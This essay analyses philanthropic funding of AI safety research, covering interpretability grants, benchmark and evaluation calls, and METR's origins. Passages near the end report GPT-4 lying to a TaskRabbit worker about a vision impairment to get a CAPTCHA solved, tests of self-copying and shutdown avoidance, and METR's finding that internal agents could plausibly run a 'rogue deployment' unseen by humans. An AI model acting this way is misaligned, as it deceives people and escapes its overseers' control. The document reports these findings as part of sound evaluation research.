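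The interpretability search used phrases such as "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders" and "probing". An earlier version included the word "interpretability" alone and returned several times as many papers, most of them ordinary machine-learning research. The narrower search found 34 papers in 2020 and 657 in 2025. The dataset has only $1.04 million in itemised interpretability grants. The compiler divided papers by dollars for each research direction and found that interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as its funding would predict, which suggests that the research depended little on philanthropy.

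The dataset has no itemised funding for evaluations before 2024 and about $96.7 million from 2024 on, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. But groups were already testing models for dangerous capabilities by 2023. This would make the funders look late in both subfields.

Neither result is reliable when checked against the funders' own records. The dataset has 79 itemised grants from all funders over two decades, while Coefficient Giving alone made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025.

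### Recounting the interpretability grants

In 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded EleutherAI $2,642,273 over four years so that Nora Belrose could work on interpretability there and hire others to help. That grant alone is two and a half times the dataset's total for the whole subfield.

David Bau's group at Northeastern University also received more than the dataset's total. Open Philanthropy gave it $562,128 in November 2022 to study large language models. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University* lists another $116,072 in September 2023 for a postdoctoral position for Sam Marks, and its *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* lists a further $1,095,017 in 2024. At Harvard, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas received $1 million from Open Philanthropy, partly to study whether language models form an internal picture of the user.

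Atticus Geiger's group received $737,000 in September 2024. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* lists research, course materials and a mentorship programme as the grant's purposes, so it could reasonably count as funding for either interpretability or field-building.

Open Philanthropy's smaller grants included $230,000 for the start-up Leap Labs, recorded in *Leap Labs Interpretability Research*, and $70,000 for Neel Nanda's independent research. Open Philanthropy also gave the nonprofit FAR AI $50,000 for work with the researcher Alex Tamkin, then $100,000 for Tamkin's attempt to design a more interpretable kind of network.

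These ten grants add up to $6.6 million, not counting the awards of April 2022. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives the total for those awards as $16.6 million, a figure the foundation updated as recently as May 2025. It names 24 researchers, six of them under interpretability: the five on Open Philanthropy's list and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel. There is no breakdown by person, but if all 24 received the same amount, the six interpretability researchers got about $4.2 million.

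That makes roughly $10.8 million, ten times the dataset's figure. This is a minimum, because it includes nothing from SFF, the LTFF or Open Philanthropy's general support. If only this total were corrected, interpretability would have three to four times as many papers as its funding predicts, rather than 37 times. Even that ratio means little, because the compiler probably missed grants in the other research directions too.

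### Did the interpretability money lead the papers?

The table shows the dataset's paper counts next to the awards above that have a known year. "All AI safety" comes from a separate search that counts each safety paper once, whatever its topic. The 2022 awards figure includes the estimated $4.2 million from April.

| Year | Interpretability papers | Growth | All AI safety papers | Growth | Known interpretability awards |
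|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | – | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 69 | 103% | 351 | – | – |
| 2022 | 81 | 17% | 427 | 22% | $4.7 million |
| 2023 | 125 | 54% | 890 | 108% | $2.8 million |
| 2024 | 257 | 106% | 2,191 | 146% | $1.8 million |
| 2025 | 657 | 156% | 3,813 | 74% | – |

The number of interpretability papers doubled in 2021, before any of these awards. This is only weak evidence that researcher momentum drove the growth, because the increase was 35 papers and a few active groups could have written them. There was also some philanthropic funding that year, including $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy to Redwood Research.

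After 2022, the pattern seems more consistent with funding having contributed to growth. Growth was slow in the year of the April awards and then increased every year, as one would expect if the money took a year or more to produce papers.

But safety papers on all topics increased even faster than interpretability papers at first. Between 2021 and 2025 they multiplied by 10.9, and interpretability papers by 9.5. Whatever drove the growth was therefore not specific to interpretability. ChatGPT and company hiring, for example, drew people into every branch of the field. This comparison is a crude difference-in-differences estimate, and a weak one, because Open Philanthropy also funded the other branches. It would miss any effect the money had on all branches equally.

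The search results overstate the growth somewhat, because some of the increase comes from new terms for existing research interests. Few researchers used the phrase "sparse autoencoder" for this kind of work before 2023, and a 2020 study of the inside of a vision network may have used terms that the search didn't include.

The known grants, which total $10.8 million, could have paid directly for about a tenth to a fifth of the roughly 1,120 interpretability papers written from 2022 to 2025. This estimate assumes that a paper takes six months to a year of one doctoral student's time and costs $50,000 to $100,000 in total, so the grants would cover between 110 and 220 papers. The actual share is lower because some of the money is for work after 2025. To explain most of the growth, the grants would have to have worked indirectly, for example by training people whom others later employed or by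 producing tools and ideas that unfunded researchers used.

Acknowledgments in published papers show a similar pattern. In 2026 a small team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three leading machine-learning conferences, and found 2,328 on AI safety. They then searched the full texts for links to safety organisations and funders. Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 of the safety papers, about 5%, which was twelve times as many as credited the LTFF, the next most common philanthropic funder. Around 600 safety papers had a link to at least one organisation or funder on the team's list. The linked share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026.

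The search missed some acknowledgments and covered only conference papers, while much safety research appears in reports and blog posts. Even so, most of the growth at these conferences seems to have come from people whom the safety funders did not pay directly. The funders may still have influenced them in ways that acknowledgments don't record.

### Evaluation money before 2024

The dataset's start date for evaluations funding is wrong. The compiler entered SFF's giving as one total per year, so no SFF grant to an evaluator could appear under evaluations. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* records that SFF gave $325,000 in 2023 to ARC Evals, the team that became METR. SFF also funded Apollo Research that year, and Open Philanthropy made a grant to Apollo in June 2023.

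The amount for later years is not much more reliable, because it leaves out much of the philanthropic money and counts government money not yet spent. It includes only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, while the October 2024 analysis found about $19 million from that funder for evaluations and benchmarks in 2024 alone. Almost 80% of the $96.7 million comes from government bodies, and most of that is the announced budgets of new institutes in Canada and Australia, which run for four or five years and cover more than evaluations.

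The corrected dates show that philanthropic money reached the specialist evaluators at least a year earlier than the dataset suggests, around the time they took their present form. Whether they could have started without it depends on each evaluator's history.

Counting papers is also a poor way to measure evaluators' work, because organisations such as METR mostly test models and publish reports on their own sites. The conference count has 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations across all years and 657 on interpretability. (The preprint count for 2025 is also 657, by coincidence.) A fair timing test for evaluations would compare the grants with staff numbers, or with the number of new models that outsiders tested before release, but nobody has compiled either series.

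### Money that no label captures

Even with a complete list of grants, the total for each subfield would depend on how each grant was classified, as Redwood Research's funding shows. After the $9.4 million of 2021, Open Philanthropy gave Redwood another $10.7 million in 2022 and about half that amount in 2023. The July 2026 dataset lists this funding under AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm even if they try to. Redwood is now best known for that subject, but it didn't set out its control agenda until 2023. In 2022 its staff were working on interpretability, including the GPT-2 study by Wang and colleagues.

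The compiler in effect classified the early grants by what Redwood did later. If a quarter of the $20.1 million from 2021 and 2022 paid for interpretability, the $10.8 million above would rise by $5 million, and the first large sum would date from 2021, before the GPT-2 study and the academic awards. That change in classification alone would make the timing test favour the funders more than it does now.

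Fellowships raise the same difficulty. In 2019, Open Philanthropy made its first grant, of $250,000, to the programme that became MATS. Coefficient Giving describes the programme then as a side project of some students linked to a Stanford initiative. Databases list such money under field-building or talent, but many MATS fellows write interpretability papers, and MATS hosted the most AI safety research in the conference count, with 48 papers. The share of a fellowship's budget that supports interpretability belongs in the interpretability total, but funders don't publish that share.

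The largest omission from the grant totals is company spending. McAleese estimated that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller firm, Conjecture, together spent about $32 million a year on their safety teams, with a range of $19–54 million. For Anthropic, McAleese assumed 10 to 40 safety staff at about $600,000 each. McAleese thought the total was probably too low, since companies spend more than nonprofits on computing. The estimate is also old and has no separate figure for interpretability, although Anthropic in particular had a large team working on it. If even a third of the $32 million went to interpretability, the companies spent as much on it in a single year as the total of all the philanthropic grants identified above. The grant totals also exclude investors' money, such as the $50 million that Goodfire, a company founded to work on interpretability, raised in one round.

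Whether the money came before the papers depends on which funding is counted. If the interpretability total includes only grants with "interpretability" in their titles, the money is small and late. Including general support and fellowships makes the total larger and the money earlier. If company salaries are also included, philanthropy accounts for a minority of the total.

### Why the order of events cannot settle the question

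Even with perfect data, the order of grants and papers would not show whether the funding made a difference. A grant comes before the paper it pays for even if the researcher would have done the work anyway.

Suppose that money would come before papers 90% of the time if funding had caused the growth, and 70% of the time if funders had only picked researchers who were already going to write the papers. (Both numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule, someone who thought the two explanations equally likely, and then learned that the money came first, would raise the probability that funding caused the growth from 50% to 56%.

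Grantmakers also read drafts, talk to researchers about their plans and try to fund subjects just before they take off. If a funder is good at this, its grants will come before the growth in a field even when they didn't cause it. Coefficient Giving describes something similar in its account of its 2025 call for proposals. Its staff saw that more capable models were making experimental safety research easier, concluded that money and people had become the main shortage, and issued the call in response. The money came before the papers of 2025 and 2026 but after this change in the research.

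Funding may have influenced papers even if they appeared before the money was paid. A professor might begin an interpretability project to strengthen a grant application, and publish the first results before hearing whether the grant was approved. Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals could have prompted work in this way months before anyone was paid.

The delay between a grant and its results makes it harder to compare the timing of funding and papers. A professor who received an award in April 2022 might recruit a doctoral student that autumn, post a first preprint in mid-2023 and present it at a conference at the end of the year. Belrose's grant at EleutherAI runs until about the end of 2027. Some grants have no clear connection to papers. In the July 2026 dataset, Open Philanthropy's technical safety giving rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million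 of the 2017 total was a single general support grant to OpenAI.

Economists have a more formal version of the timing test, known as Granger causality. It checks whether past funding helps to predict the number of papers once the earlier number of papers is known:

$$\log P_t = a + b\,\log P_{t-1} + c\,\log M_{t-k} + e_t$$

Here *P* is the number of papers in a year, *M* is the money awarded *k* years earlier, and *e* is the part of *P* that the formula doesn't explain. A clearly positive *c* would mean that funding helps predict later papers beyond what the existing trend predicts. It would not prove that funding caused the papers, for the reasons given earlier, and in this case nobody can estimate *c*. The known interpretability awards cover three years, which with a one-year delay leaves three data points for three unknowns (*a*, *b* and *c*), so the formula would fit almost any three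 points perfectly.

Dates are more useful for studying individual researchers than a whole field. Bau, who was known for his work on vision networks, received money in 2022 to study language models. The grant may have prompted this change of subject, unless his plans or drafts from before the grant already dealt with language models.

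## What did Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals ask for, and did researchers change course?

Between October 2021 and February 2025, Open Philanthropy issued five calls for proposals that covered interpretability, evaluations or closely related work. Each call is dated and describes the research the funder wanted, so it can be compared with the recipients' earlier and later work.

### The 2021 call

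In October 2021, Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million over two years for projects in four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving the human feedback used to train AI systems, interpretability, and making AI truthful and honest. Anyone could apply until 10 January 2022. Applicants had to explain how their project, if successful, would help prevent AI systems from taking power away from people. Recipients had to send a three-page progress report every six months.

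Chris Olah, by then at Anthropic, wrote the interpretability section of the call, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021), who ran the call, published as *Interpretability*. Olah compared the numbers in a trained network to machine code. Engineers catch many software faults by reading the code, including faults that nobody thought to test for. Olah wanted researchers to translate networks into algorithms that people can read in the same way. An auditor could then notice, for example, that a model behaves well only during training.

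Olah preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a network to a loose account of the whole. Methods had to work on standard networks and find computations that the researcher had not expected, and they could not require vastly more effort as models grew.

The long-term goal was to understand one modern network completely, and Olah suggested several ways to demonstrate this. Researchers could explain what every neuron does in terms of the neurons that feed into it, rebuild the network by hand from their theory without looking at the original, or explain every connection. For instance, in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, a neuron that detects wheels feeds into one that detects cars. That connection should be positive only at the bottom of the car detector's field of view, because cars have wheels at the bottom. A project could succeed without reaching the goal, as long as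 it made progress toward it.

The goal was still far off. Olah estimated that researchers understood about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons, and the largest circuit they had explained contained about 50,000 parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, 3.5 million times as many. Olah therefore especially wanted proposals for studying larger models. He also asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network into a version in which no neuron serves several unrelated functions, which sparse autoencoders later became a popular way to attempt. Other questions he listed as relevant to safety included how language models store facts and how they learn from examples in their prompts.

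Open Philanthropy asked the best-known researcher in the subfield to write down the research agenda he and his colleagues were already pursuing, and offered to pay other people to work on it.

### Who received the money

Open Philanthropy put the awards at about $15.7 million in a March 2024 update. The $16.6 million given earlier is Good Ventures' figure, updated in May 2025. Open Philanthropy listed five recipients under interpretability: David Bau of Northeastern University, Eugene Belilovsky of Concordia, Ruth Fong of Princeton, Surya Ganguli of Stanford and Roger Grosse of Toronto.

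The list of recipients had changed since 2022. An earlier version of Open Philanthropy's page gave a total of $14.5 million, and its interpretability recipients included Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang but not Ganguli. MacDiarmid and Wang were listed without an institution, as were two people under other headings. All four are missing from the later list, which makes the call look more academic than it was. The later list also leaves out the people whom a grant was most likely to affect, since independent researchers have no university salary to rely on.

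Only two of the 23 people on the later list, David McAllester and Michael Wellman, were included for measuring and forecasting risks. Two years later, many more people responded to an Open Philanthropy call about measurement.

### The 2023 call for agent benchmarks

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and developers soon began connecting such models to tools, such as a web browser, to build agents. In November, Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks that would show how close these agents were to doing important real-world work. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote most of the text, noted that experts disagreed widely about this and that existing tests could not settle the matter. Most of these tests were self-contained questions, games or simple errands on the web, and an agent could do them all perfectly without being able to do anyone's job.

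Cotra and her colleagues wanted benchmarks with three properties, the "three Cs":

- **Construct validity.** A high score should mean that the agent really has the skill in question. This favoured tasks from actual professions over games.
- **Consequential tasks.** The hardest tasks should matter if an agent can do them, and should take a human expert at least a few hours. An extreme example was Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to ask an AI system to make a million dollars.
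- **A continuous scale.** Scores should rise gradually as agents improve, so that people get some warning. Benchmark designers could give partial credit or include tasks of many different lengths.

Open Philanthropy was willing to accept benchmarks that were expensive, needed human graders or gave slightly different results each time. Ten or twenty tasks could be enough for a benchmark. The funder ruled out tests of a model's values or of whether it refuses harmful requests, and projects whose main aim was to build a better agent.

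Open Philanthropy expected to pay between $300,000 and $3 million per project, and closed the call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants. It gave out another $2 million through the companion call, *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems* built from language models. That call was open to almost any other way of studying the subject, such as polls, interviews with companies or randomised trials of whether AI makes workers more productive. One grant paid for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects.

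Measurement attracted much more funding in 2023 than in 2021, and much of the difference probably came from AI progress. Open Philanthropy had wanted better measurement all along, but in 2021 there were hardly any agents worth testing. In 2023 the grants could also be larger, and Open Philanthropy was asking for tests of what agents can do rather than studies of specific failures such as reward hacking. The lists of applicants would help to check this explanation, because they would show whether few people applied in 2021 or many applied and reviewers rejected them.

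### What the benchmark grants paid for

Eleven grants that can be traced to the benchmark call add up to $16.3 million, about two thirds of the total. Three of them, worth $6.7 million together, were for testing hacking skills.

The largest of these was $2.9 million for Percy Liang's group at Stanford, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. The result was Cybench, which Liang built with the computer scientist Dan Boneh, the law professor Daniel Ho and a team of students. Stanford Law School's *AI Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins Cybersecurity Prize* reports that one of its lead designers was a law student.

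*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from hacking competitions, in which teams break into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text. It measures each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which was almost 25 hours for the hardest task. Without hints, the agents tested solved only tasks that the fastest team had finished in 11 minutes or less, which left plenty of room for later models to improve.

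Zhang and colleagues posted the paper on 15 August 2024, a month after the recorded date of the grant. A team of 27 could hardly have built and run the benchmark in a month, so they must have started before the grant. But the call had opened nine months before the paper was posted, and may well have prompted the project.

The nonprofit FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, received $2.9 million in March 2024 for biology benchmarks, according to Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*. Its LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about tasks such as reading figures, planning experiments and working with DNA sequences. FutureHouse published 80% of them and kept the rest private to check whether later models had seen the public questions in training. Multiple-choice questions don't fit well with a call about agents,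 so the funder seems to have applied its criteria flexibly.

According to Coefficient Giving, the British and American AI safety institutes were soon using both benchmarks to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. But an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten human experts in two of the five LAB-Bench categories that the testers used. The funder also acknowledged that Cybench measures only a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability. It does not test whether a model can discover the rare, previously unknown flaws that the most capable attackers use.

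The other two hacking grants went to universities. Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* lists $2.1 million for a project led by Alex Leader, Dan Zhao and He He, and Open Philanthropy gave $1.7 million to Yizheng Chen's group at the University of Maryland.

Several grants were for testing whether AI can do research:

- The Center for Open Science got $1.7 million to test how well models evaluate, repeat and conduct scientific studies (Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark*).
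- The Algorithmic Research Group got $1.05 million to measure how much agents could speed up AI research (Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)*).
- Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton professor known for criticising AI hype, got $863,000 for a benchmark on the same subject (Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*).
- Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford got $880,000 to study whether agents can come up with good research ideas (Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*).

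Open Philanthropy gave a further $518,000 towards a data-science benchmark by a group at Cambridge. The remaining two grants, to Princeton and Carnegie Mellon for software engineering and office work, caused a dispute.

### The two calls of 2025

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy opened a new call for proposals on capability evaluations, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It wanted tasks that take world-class experts days, because tasks that take an expert a few hours were no longer hard enough. It also wanted a high score to be convincing evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Many existing tests could only show that a model was still too weak to be dangerous. Open Philanthropy also invited work on predicting capabilities and on giving outside testers secure access to companies' models.

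At about the same time, Open Philanthropy announced a larger call for technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) set aside roughly $40 million to spend over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. The call covered 21 research areas, and applicants started by submitting a 300-word expression of interest. Grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million and pay for anything from access to commercial models to a new organisation.

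Seven of the 21 areas were about making models more transparent, but the funder's priorities had changed since Olah's prompt. Only one of the seven was among the eight areas the funder marked as favourites. That area was using knowledge of a model's internals for practical tasks, such as finding inputs that make the model misbehave. The funder's staff noted that interpretability methods had rarely outperformed methods that treat the model as a black box. They also wanted alternatives to sparse autoencoders, which by then dominated the search for features. Olah had welcomed networks designed to be easier to understand, provided they performed as well as ordinary ones, but in 2025 the funder set a high bar for such proposals.

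There seems to be no public total for what either 2025 call paid out, but a few awards are known. The computer scientist Huan Sun won two grants under the technical call, according to a September 2025 university notice reproduced by Granted AI, a grants directory. Sun had helped create Mind2Web, a set of web tasks that Open Philanthropy listed as an example of an eligible benchmark in its 2023 call. In 2024 she published on attacks against AI agents, so she was working on safety before the 2025 call opened. Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi received $412,500 for work on safer AI systems, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). That grant may also have come through this call.

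In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Open Philanthropy admitted that it should have acted sooner on its view that better AI had made technical safety work more valuable, and that it was now "playing catch-up". Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants there, wrote that the organisation had too few grantmakers, partly because it struggled to hire them. He also wrote that when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. The 2025 technical call was partly a test of how much demand there was.

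Coefficient Giving now expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. It has also become more active in starting organisations itself, instead of waiting for proposals. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

### Did the interpretability recipients change course?

A rough way to check whether the five interpretability recipients changed course is to compare the main subjects of their papers before and after Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022.

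| Recipient | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| David Bau | What individual units do in vision networks and image generators | How language models store and use facts |
| Eugene Belilovsky | Methods for training networks | Training methods, and the reliability of pictures that show what a neuron detects |
| Ruth Fong | Explaining the decisions of image classifiers | Mostly the same, with more attention to whether the explanations help people |
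| Surya Ganguli | Theory of learning, and neuroscience | The same, and how transformers learn from examples in a prompt |
| Roger Grosse | Training methods and statistical theory | Which training examples influence a language model's answers |

Bau had already turned to language models when he received the grant, so it probably helped him expand a line of work he had already chosen. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper by Bau and colleagues that made his group known for work on language models, appeared in February 2022, two months before the award. The call could still have encouraged the paper, since four months before it appeared Olah had asked how language models store facts. But in 2020 Bau had published a method for changing the rules an image generator follows by editing one of its layers, and the GPT paper applied much the same idea to facts.

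Belilovsky is the researcher most likely to have changed course. He had mainly worked on training methods, but in 2023 he and his colleagues showed that someone could tamper with a network to make the standard pictures of what its neurons detect misleading. Researchers had relied on such pictures for the circuits work that Olah recommended. But Belilovsky also continued to publish on training.

Grosse's case is harder to judge because a company was involved. He wrote his best-known paper on the new subject, published in 2023, mostly with Anthropic staff. It also relied on a mathematical shortcut he had helped develop in 2015 for training networks. Ganguli took up one of Olah's questions, how models learn from their prompts, but mainly by comparing the models' predictions with those of ideal statistical methods. Neither was translating a network's parameters into readable algorithms, which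 was Olah's first requirement.

Four of the five therefore turned at least part of their attention to language models or the transformers behind them. That is weak evidence for the call, because a great many AI researchers did the same after ChatGPT. Suppose that 60% of similar professors would have done so without a grant (an invented figure). The chance that at least four out of five would do so is then

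$$5 \times 0.6^4 \times 0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.34$$

or about one in three, even if the grants had no effect.

### Did the benchmark recipients?

Most of the benchmark recipients whose earlier work is easy to check were already building benchmarks. Graham Neubig's group at Carnegie Mellon had released WebArena, a set of realistic web tasks, in July 2023, and Open Philanthropy mentioned it in the call as the kind of project that would qualify. Karthik Narasimhan's group at Princeton had released SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, a month before the call. Liang had led a large comparison of language models in 2022. This fits Myers's finding that scientists mostly answer calls close to their past work.

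The call may have changed what these researchers measured. Liang's earlier benchmarks were not about hacking, but after Cybench his group built another hacking benchmark, released in 2025. Neubig's group published TheAgentCompany in December 2024. It tests agents on the work of a simulated software firm, including the work of managers and accountants, and closely matches the grant description.

He He and Hashimoto both received money in 2022 for work on truthful and honest AI. Two years later, He He was helping to lead a project on hacking tests, and Hashimoto was testing AI's research ideas. Both researchers' funded subjects changed along with the funder's priorities. But He He's two co-leaders may have brought the idea and the expertise to the project. Liang and Hashimoto also commented on a draft of the 2023 call, so researchers may also have influenced the funder.

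None of this shows what the recipients would have done without the money. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed out on funding might. The 2021 call had two stages, so Open Philanthropy should know who passed the first and failed the second. The original proposals would also help, because they show what each applicant planned before receiving any money. A list of papers cannot show whether a grant let a professor hire more students, or whether those students stayed in the subfield.

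### The dispute over grants to people who build agents

In July 2024, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to two of the benchmark grants, $1,045,620 for Narasimhan and $547,452 for Neubig. Both professors were also trying to make agents more capable. Narasimhan said his goal was to build intelligent agents, and Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, a company whose main product was an open-source software agent. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would not want a safety funder to support such work.

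Open Philanthropy excluded projects to build more capable agents, according to the slides for its webinar on the calls, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*. Max Nadeau, who worked on the calls, said at the webinar that grantees would need to put some effort into building a good agent, since a weak one would make the underlying model look less capable than it is. He expected most of the work to go into measurement.

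Cotra had also asked 47 experienced people in AI safety whether the plan would do more harm than good. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea. The survey was not anonymous and Cotra had influence over funding in the field, so some may have been reluctant to tell her the plan was bad. She also chose whom to ask. Oliver Habryka, one of the supporters, thought that paying for a $5 million training run would be bad but that smaller experiments were probably fine.

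Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to the critic that a funder can reasonably support the useful part of a researcher's work even if another part is harmful, and that the grant might draw time away from the harmful part. Benchmarks suit this approach because it is unusually easy to tell whether the grantee has delivered a good one. Cotton-Barratt was less sure that the benchmarks would be worth the price. The critic pointed out that the research group Epoch AI was offering about $100,000 for someone to lead a mathematics benchmark for six months. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the grants seemed high by that standard, but thought they were normal for academic research. Another commenter thought the two grants would be worthwhile if they brought ten new people into AI safety, but probably not if they brought only one.

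The critic was right that a benchmark can speed up AI development. Companies competed to advertise their SWE-bench scores, which gave them a reason to improve on those tasks. But Narasimhan's group had published SWE-bench before the call opened, and companies were already spending far more than $1.6 million on better agents, so these two grants probably added little acceleration. The benefit is also uncertain, since professors who were already producing prominent benchmarks might have produced the next ones without Open Philanthropy.

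### Was it wise to spend so much on evaluations?

The analyst who found that evaluations and benchmarks made up 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2024 worried that the world would learn exactly when dangerous AI arrived and then do nothing about it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the four people in Cotra's survey who had no idea whether the plan was good. He feared that tests might miss the real problems and so create a false sense of security. He also doubted that anyone had a workable plan for responding to a bad test result.

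Nadeau replied to the analyst that evaluations can make people more willing to adopt safeguards, especially costly ones. Tests show what a model can do now and, when repeated, how fast that is changing. If the results are alarming, they give companies and governments a new reason to act. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy added that companies' promises about safeguards depend on such tests.

There is some evidence for this. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" risk level for biological and chemical misuse, which requires stronger safeguards under a policy OpenAI had already adopted. The example shows that a test can trigger precautions a company has already promised, but persuading a company or a government to promise them is harder. It is also weak evidence about the Open Philanthropy grants in particular, since OpenAI runs many tests of its own.

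Many specialists shared the funder's enthusiasm. In a survey of experts, six of the ten approaches to AI safety research rated most promising were about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Several of these had ratings from only three or four people, though, and experts who choose to rate evaluations may be more likely to work on them.

In the 2025 essay *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen, two of the funder's leaders, agree that evaluations only identify risks and that other work has to reduce them. The balance between the two therefore matters. A shortage of grantmakers may have tilted it towards evaluations in 2024, since benchmark proposals are easier to compare and their results easier to check than those of more speculative research. The $40 million technical call moved the balance back the following year by focusing mostly on finding, preventing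 and controlling misbehaviour in AI systems.

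## Would METR and Apollo Research exist without philanthropic money?

A grant could have made much more difference to the founders of METR and Apollo Research than to most of the professors who answered Open Philanthropy's calls. Those professors already had salaries and laboratories, while the founders had to find money for wages and computing before they could test anything. Both organisations and several of their funders have published dated accounts, so readers can check which funding arrived before each step.

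### METR began inside another nonprofit

After leaving OpenAI, Beth Barnes started a project in 2022 to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. The project, ARC Evals, was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), so she did not have to set up an organisation first. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, had founded ARC in 2021 as a small nonprofit for theoretical work on AI safety.

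ARC relied on donations. Open Philanthropy lists two general support grants to it, one of $265,000 and one of $1,250,000 in November 2022. The larger grant was the same size as one from FTX's foundation that ARC decided to return. ARC also paid theorists, so it is unclear how much of the money went to evaluations.

Open Philanthropy's influence went beyond money. METR's old home page lists two advisers, Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, who was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Barnes's team was soon testing Anthropic's models. Some critics have doubted METR's independence for this reason.

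Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team tested whether the model could acquire money, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. In one trial, GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. This became a famous example of AI deception, though a researcher was operating the browser for the model. GPT-4 failed at the larger task of surviving and spreading on its own.

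That summer the team published its first full report. Barnes announced it in *ARC Evals new report*, along with partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers built four simple agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks, such as finding a password in a set of files or tricking a particular person into revealing one. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

According to METR's *Updates*, ARC announced in September 2023 that its evaluations team would become a separate nonprofit. The team took the name METR on 4 December.

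### What METR has found

METR is best known for its 50% time horizons. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour. They estimate that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as the average from 2019 to 2025.

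Models are weaker at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The speed of improvement is better established than the exact horizons. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's human times were all off by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same is true of the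 new tasks, an estimated horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that models have almost as much trouble with a task that takes a person two minutes as with one that takes 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

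METR has also run a randomised trial of AI tools with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. More recently, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR staff examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without any human knowing. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported another study, which found that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had sped up 1.9-fold since that month. METR thought AI had probably caused much of this but had no decisive evidence.

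### Who pays for METR

In October 2024 METR received a share of an award much larger than any it had won before. The award came from the Audacious Project, a group of donors, including the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, that picks a few ambitious charitable projects each year. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, the group raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, 52 times what SFF had given ARC Evals in 2023. RAND's work was mostly on how people could misuse AI.

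The other winners that year included projects on school meals in Africa, new uses for existing drugs and the Great Barrier Reef. Without Canary, these donors would probably have spent the money on something other than AI safety. The award therefore added to the field's funding, whereas a grant from an AI safety funder often uses money that would otherwise have gone to another AI safety project.

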